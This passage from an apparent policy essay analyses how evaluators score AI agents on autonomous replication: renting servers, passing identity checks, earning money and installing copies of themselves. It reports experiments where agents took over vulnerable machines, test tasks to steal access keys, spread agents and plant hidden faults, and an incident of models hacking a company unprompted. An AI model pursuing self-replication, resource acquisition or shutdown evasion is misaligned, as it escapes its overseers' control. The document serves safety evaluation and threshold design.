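| 5. Server | Simulated: agent logged in and received a free container | Performed by takeover, on vulnerable machines that the researchers supplied | Researchers bought the boxes | Simulated: agent reached imitation devices with no login | Computer supplied |
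| 6. Model | Performed | Performed | Researchers did it by hand | Performed, with a smaller model | Supplied as an online service |
| 7. Bill | Researchers paid | Researchers paid | Researchers paid | Researchers paid | Firm paid for model use; agents paid small business costs |

Agents performed the sixth link in three of the five experiments, often with high success rates. No agent in any of them rented a server, passed an identity check or earned enough to pay a bill. The Bottleneck agents came closest to the seventh link because they bought services with a limited budget, but they could not have continued for long.

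The difference between the technical steps and the earning steps probably has several causes. An agent can see at once whether an installation has worked, but it usually learns nothing from a possible client's silence. Email companies and forums also block senders who send too many messages, whereas an agent can retry an installation without that risk.

The experiments may exaggerate this difference. The copying tests used machines that had no defences or whose login was in the instructions, while the Bottleneck agents dealt with real people and companies. Agents would do worse on the technical tasks if they had to find and break into well-defended servers, and they would appear to earn more if they sold to simulated customers who always answered. Earnings look better in the same way in tests that credit agents with freelance fees.

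No published run appears to have completed all seven links without help. Dogariu and Pouwelse's file-sharing system comes closest to a self-supporting server, but it relied on scripted decisions and simulated income. Combining results from separate experiments doesn't substitute for a full run. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 81% by a success rate for earning would mix an agent that took over a free machine with one that had to pay for its own, and no single run would follow both routes.

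To test the full chain, evaluators could give an agent $300 and no accounts, let it choose how to get a server and a model, and make it pay for both from that balance for at least two billing periods. They would have to supply an identity or limit the agent to hosts that don't require one. Even if the run failed in the first week, evaluators would learn whether the agent couldn't open an account, rented too early, or never found anyone willing to pay.

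## Building scores and thresholds from partial success

Until someone repeats a full run often enough to measure a success rate, evaluators mostly have lists of subtask results. To compare two agents, they need a rule for combining each list into a score, and different rules can rank the agents in opposite orders. To decide when a developer must add safeguards, they also need a threshold, a result at which someone has committed to act.

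### Six ways to score two agents

Suppose evaluators test two agents on the seven links. Agent A succeeds 95% of the time on six of them and never passes the seventh, the identity check. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on all seven. The table treats the links as independent and allows one try at each.

| Score | Question it answers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | What share of separate attempts succeed? | 81% | 80% |
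| Subtasks above 50% | How many of the steps can the agent usually do? | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Weakest link | What is the worst obstacle? | 0% | 80% |
| Product | How often would a single pass through all the links succeed? | 0% | 21% |
| Furthest milestone | How many links does a run complete before it fails? | 2.7 on average | 3.2 on average |
| Full-chain success | How often does the agent really finish? | Only full runs can show this | Only full runs can show this |

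A has a slightly higher average because its strong results on the other subtasks offset its failure at the identity check. The average is a reasonable measure if a person assigns the agent one step at a time, but it is misleading if the agent has to do everything alone, since A would stop at the identity check every time.

Counting the subtasks with success rates above 50% gives a barely adequate rate the same credit as an excellent one. An agent that succeeds 51% of the time on every subtask gets the maximum score, but it would complete the full chain in only 0.9% of runs.

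The furthest milestone depends heavily on where an obstacle falls. If A failed at opening an account instead, it would complete no links, and if it failed only at paying the bill, it would complete five on average. Evaluators can measure this score only by running the chain, so it includes handover errors, and it is still somewhat informative when no run finishes. But it doesn't measure performance on the links after the obstacle.

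The weakest link is useful because it limits the whole chain without any assumption about independence. If handovers cause no new failures, the agent can't complete the chain more often than it completes its weakest link. There is also a lower limit, because the chain can't fail more often than the sum of the links' failure rates:

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(full chain) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

where pᵢ is the success rate at link i. For B, the failure rates add up to 140%, so the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. For an agent that succeeds 97% of the time at each link, the limits are 79% and 97%. Whether the links are independent therefore matters much less once an agent is very reliable.

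If a person passes the identity check for A and hands over the verified account, A completes the other six links in 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of runs. The same help raises B's success rate only from 21% to 26%, and a person would have to supply six of B's seven links before B overtook A's 74%. A is therefore more worrying than B if somebody might help, but less worrying if the agent has leaked and is running alone.

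A's score of zero may also be unreliable. Ten failures in ten tries at the identity check are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. At that rate, A would complete the chain about 23% of the time, slightly more often than B.

None of the six scores suits subtasks that are alternatives. Suppose an agent could earn enough money by freelancing, selling a product, or persuading someone to pay, and each method has a 20% chance of working. If the agent has time to try all three and they are independent, it gets the money 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time. Averaging the three chances would give 20%, and multiplying them would give 0.8%, as if the agent had to succeed in all three ways. Evaluators should combine the alternatives within each link before they combine the links.

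### Counting the best of several tries

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success at a single step. Many report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A step with a 10% success rate has a pass@10 of about 65%. Seven such steps would all clear a 50% bar, and someone reading a table of results might conclude that the agent can do everything. Yet an agent attempting all seven steps in a row without help would succeed once in ten million tries.

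Neither of those numbers measures how well an agent would do with ten tries at each step. If it noticed every failure and lost nothing by failing, it would complete the chain 0.65⁷ ≈ 5% of the time. That is far below the 65% for each step, but high enough to matter if someone ran 100 copies.

To estimate pass@k, evaluators usually run more than k attempts and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success. If one of ten attempts succeeds, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 41%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

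Pass@k is the right measure when each attempt takes little time or money, failures have no lasting effects, and the agent can tell which attempt worked. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) shows how this depends on the task. For coding questions from its job interviews, OpenAI reported pass@128, because each question comes with tests. A model could write 128 programs, run the tests and submit only a program that passed. With a 1% success rate per program, it would succeed 72% of the time. For repairs to real software, OpenAI's main measure was pass@1, because an engineer has to submit a change without seeing the tests used to grade it.

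In the seven-link chain, pass@k therefore suits installing a model but not the identity check, where one rejected document can spoil later attempts. It partly suits finding a client, because there are many possible clients but a complaint can get the account the agent uses to reach them closed.

The choice of k can also change which model looks best. On a set of machine-learning competitions, o1-preview and o1 did about equally well with few attempts. With ten attempts, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions, 10 percentage points more than o1 without its safety measures. An evaluator who reports pass@k should therefore also report pass@1, and choose a k no larger than the number of attempts the agent could make in real use.

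### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. One trigger for stricter safeguards was a test of early ability to replicate. Each task in the test was supposed to take a human expert between two and eight hours. The scoring used a very generous version of pass@10, in which a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

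Anthropic chose one in ten because it thought developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great difficulty, not because it expected an agent to get ten tries. This reasoning seems right for tasks with quick, automatic grading, where a developer can collect many successes and train the model on them. It is less convincing for finding a client, where successes are rare and slow.

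The policy's main text called the threshold a "50% aggregate success rate", which is easy to misread. The policy listed five example tasks, so an agent had to pass three. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts at every task averages 10%, but it will often reach the threshold. If the attempts are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Success rate on each of the five tasks | Chance of reaching the threshold |
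|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 99% |

By contrast, an agent that always completed two tasks and never completed the other three would average 40% and never reach the threshold. The rule detects weak ability across many tasks rather than great strength in a few, which makes it suitable as a warning about models that somebody could soon improve.

The five tasks tested only some parts of the chain. One required the agent to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's online service to steal users' access keys, and another to write a program that spread a language-model agent between badly protected machines. The other three were to train a hidden fault into an open model, break into a service to use it without paying, and add a feature to a web framework. Two tasks came with a funded Amazon account, and Anthropic said it wasn't trying to test whether the model could get past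 checks for automated visitors. No task required the agent to earn money honestly or pass an identity check.

Anthropic's 2023 policy described a model at this threshold as unlikely to persist in the real world by itself. Its early guess at the next level included a model that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. The policy thus had a subtask alarm for the near term and a rough description of full-chain ability for later, but no test for full-chain ability.

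Anthropic also tried to measure the policy's safety margin. It planned to test its models each time their effective computing power, which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computing, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the alarm a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. A model just under the alarm at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

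*Responsible Scaling*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objects that a pass-rate rule is hard to translate into risk to society. It favors thresholds that state an absolute risk, such as a 0.01 percentage point increase in the chance of a catastrophe. The objection is right that we can infer little about harm from a rule like "half of the tasks, one time in ten." But nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, so a developer with an absolute threshold would still need a test and an argument connecting the test to the risk.

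### How developers have revised their thresholds

Anthropic dropped the automatic trigger after a year. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version turned the ARA threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but reaching it would no longer make those safeguards compulsory. The company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require them.

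The same revision dropped the preset tests and the sixfold margin. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict an exact margin. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists its shortfalls from the first year. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's best performance, such as choosing the best of several answers, which would make a low score less reassuring.

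In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, none of the four thresholds concerns acquiring resources. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers automated research, and one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last is the closest to ARA, but it is mainly about sabotage by systems that already have extensive access, for example inside an AI company, and so would not need to open an account or rent a server.

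Anthropic has also changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the recommendations by itself.

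OpenAI relied on judgement from the beginning. In its tests of o1, the main resource-acquisition tasks included registering with a cloud provider and starting a machine with a GPU, which joins the first and fifth links. The hardest was to write a web server that sold access to a language model and used the Bitcoin network to check each request. The models passed none of the main tasks, although they did well on the simplified ones, and OpenAI rated o1's autonomy as low risk. OpenAI therefore gave complete tasks more weight than partial success, the opposite of what Anthropic did in 2023.

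In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put ARA into a new group of "Research Categories", alongside abilities such as deliberately underperforming in tests. The *Preparedness Framework* says that these abilities could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for its tracked categories. OpenAI promised to develop better tests for them. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

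Both companies therefore gave ARA less weight in their rules while agents were getting better at its separate steps. One explanation is that the companies learned from the test results, since agents passed many subtasks without becoming able to support themselves. A less generous explanation is that the threshold became inconvenient as agents got closer to reaching it. The published reasons support the first explanation, but outsiders can't easily rule out the second, because developers that set their own thresholds also decide when to change them.

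### A threshold in words

In 2023, a METR researcher tried to describe the dangerous level of ability before choosing any tasks. The description was a personal sketch, not METR's official definition. In it, an agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and some money. The agent crosses the threshold if it can pay for copies of itself, set them up, and plausibly withstand attempts to shut it down.

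The agent must also cope with a few changes that might happen over a year, such as a service closing, a new type of CAPTCHA or a competitor taking its customers. To count as plausibly hard to shut down, it must be able to hide its traces or get computing power in several different ways. When a real test would be unsafe or too slow, evaluators assume favourable conditions.

This comes much closer to testing the full chain than a pass rate does, because the agent has to complete the steps in sequence and earn more than it spends. But evaluators would need a lot of judgement to apply it, and two teams could reach different verdicts on the same agent, so the researcher also proposed lists of concrete tasks.

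Almost any agent above the threshold should manage the easier of these tasks, such as opening an email account, setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing GPT-J. If a properly tested agent fails one of them, that is evidence that it can't complete the full chain. Passing all of them is only weak evidence that it can, because they are far easier than the full chain.

Other tasks are harder, and an agent could do without any particular one. They include building a booking website for a client for about $2,000, and hiring a person online to help set up a service that solves CAPTCHAs. For these, the sketch suggests a limit such as half of the tasks. Counting makes sense here because the tasks are partly alternatives, so an agent that can't build the website might still earn money through fraud. The same count works poorly for steps that an agent can't avoid, because it could pass half of them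 and still be unable to finish.

### Early alarms and late ones

A developer can set an alarm to trigger when an agent passes many subtasks, or only when it completes a full run. The first option will produce more false alarms. For example, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time at each of seven subtasks would exceed a 10% threshold on every one, but it would complete the full chain only about once in 78,000 tries.

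An early alarm that is often false can still be useful if responding to it costs little. Suppose only one in twenty agents that set off the alarm could complete the chain. Extra testing after each alarm would be worthwhile if missing the one capable agent did more than twenty times as much damage as testing one agent costs. This would not justify stopping all development after each alarm, because that costs far more. The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is.

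The monitoring that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model, a moderate precaution, adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. A company that pays such costs after several false alarms will be tempted to weaken the test.

A late alarm has few false positives, but it can easily miss a dangerous agent. If an agent completes the chain in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that ten full runs will all fail, and its first success might then happen outside the laboratory.

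Something like this may have happened with hacking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own limits*, reported on OpenAI models that had hacked another company without human direction in July 2026. Experts told her that the models may have reached a risk category that OpenAI had not declared. They were judging from outside the company, and one incident doesn't show how often a model would succeed. But it is a reason not to rely on a developer's declared level alone.

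Early alarms can also miss dangers if they count only the expected steps. The agents in Palisade's copying test took over a machine and installed a model on it, so they needed only two of the seven links. A rule that required four links would not have flagged them.

An early alarm is useful only if it comes before the danger by at least the time between tests plus the time needed to do full runs and build safeguards. If tests are three months apart, full runs take two months and safeguards take four, the alarm must come at least nine months ahead. In Palisade's test, complete success rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. At that speed, an alarm set at a 6% success rate would have left no time to spare.

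Once an agent passes nearly every subtask, an early alarm also stays on and can't show whether the next model is more dangerous, even though small gains in reliability still matter over seven links. Anthropic has had a similar problem with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

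Testing each link separately would cost about as much as testing the full chain, but full runs would take more effort. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed about $1,000 of computing for each attempt, so ten tries at each of seven links would cost up to $70,000. In the Bottleneck Labs business trial, each agent used about $400 of model time in three days. At that rate, a full run lasting two monthly billing periods would cost about $8,000, and ten would cost $80,000. Somebody would also have to supervise the full runs for two months.

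### A rule in two stages

Since early and late alarms fail in different ways, a developer could use subtasks to decide when to run the full chain, and full runs to decide when to require safeguards. Parts of this idea already exist. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for running harder tests only after easier ones showed warning signs. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, begins with low-cost tests and adds thorough ones when the models catch up.

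OpenAI's handling of Astra's hacking ability shows how the two stages might work in practice. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI's highest. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

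For resource acquisition, the rule might look like this.

| | Subtask stage | Full-run stage |
|---|---|---|
| When | For every major new model, and every three months | After an alarm from the subtasks |
| Test | Ten tries at each link, by any route | 36 runs starting with a little money and no accounts, plus a few runs with each blocked link supplied |
| Alarm | At least one success at four of the seven links, or at every link of a shorter route | Any complete run, or no clear result by a fixed date |
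| Response | Begin full runs, monitor agents more closely and start building safeguards | Finish the safeguards before giving the model wider use |

The numbers are debatable, but there is a reason for each. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time at every link would trigger the subtask alarm about 80% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would trigger it over 99% of the time. Both agents would be nowhere near completing the chain reliably, which leaves a safety margin for better scaffolding, further training and retries.

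If an agent failed all 36 full runs, evaluators could rule out a success rate above 10% with 97.5% confidence. An agent with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once in 36 runs 84% of the time, but one with a 1% rate would do so only 30% of the time. To assess lower success rates, evaluators would have to add estimates from prepared milestones. A developer worried about thousands of attempts would need the stricter calculation of how many attempts a record of failures can cover.

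The runs with a supplied link are meant to catch agents like A. Unaided, A would fail all 36 runs and look harmless. With the identity check supplied, it would complete the chain 74% of the time, so three runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one success. An evaluator would then know that A needed only a single helper, or one careless hosting company, to complete the chain. Such a result should count as an alarm unless the developer can show that the missing link is very hard to obtain.

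The fixed date prevents an unfinished test from counting as a pass. Without that date, a developer could release the model and leave the full runs unfinished for months.

### Objections to the two-stage rule

Today's leading agents would probably set off the subtask alarm immediately, so this stage adds nothing for them and their developers should go straight to full runs. The alarm would still be useful for smaller, cheaper models, which are catching up and can be run without a company's permission. It would need harder subtasks to distinguish between the leading models again.

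The full runs may also be too slow. A run that covers two monthly bills takes at least two months, and by the time it ends, the developer may have a much stronger model. Using hosts that charge by the hour or the day would shorten the runs, but an agent that can pay for a week may not be able to pay for a year. The deadline in the rule deals with the delay only by requiring safeguards without proof that they are needed, and developers will object if that happens with every model.

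Another objection is that fixed thresholds give developers an incentive to aim just below them. Anthropic's move from preset tests to written arguments avoids this and lets evaluators respond to routes nobody thought of. But a written argument is easier to adjust after the results are known. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the alarm levels in advance, let the developer argue that an alarm is false, and have someone outside the company judge the argument.

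Finally, resource acquisition may be the wrong thing to measure. An agent that can pay for a server has not yet harmed anyone, and sabotage inside an AI company or rapid automated research could be more dangerous and come sooner. The developers' current priorities reflect this view. The best reply is that an agent unable to support itself is also unlikely to do much direct damage alone, so a test that rules out the full chain also rules out many other dangers. A self-supporting agent with even a moderate ability to improve itself would be much harder to deal with, especially if it kept improving while developers were trying to slow down. This reply doesn't cover agents that do harm with access their owners gave them, which need a separate threshold.
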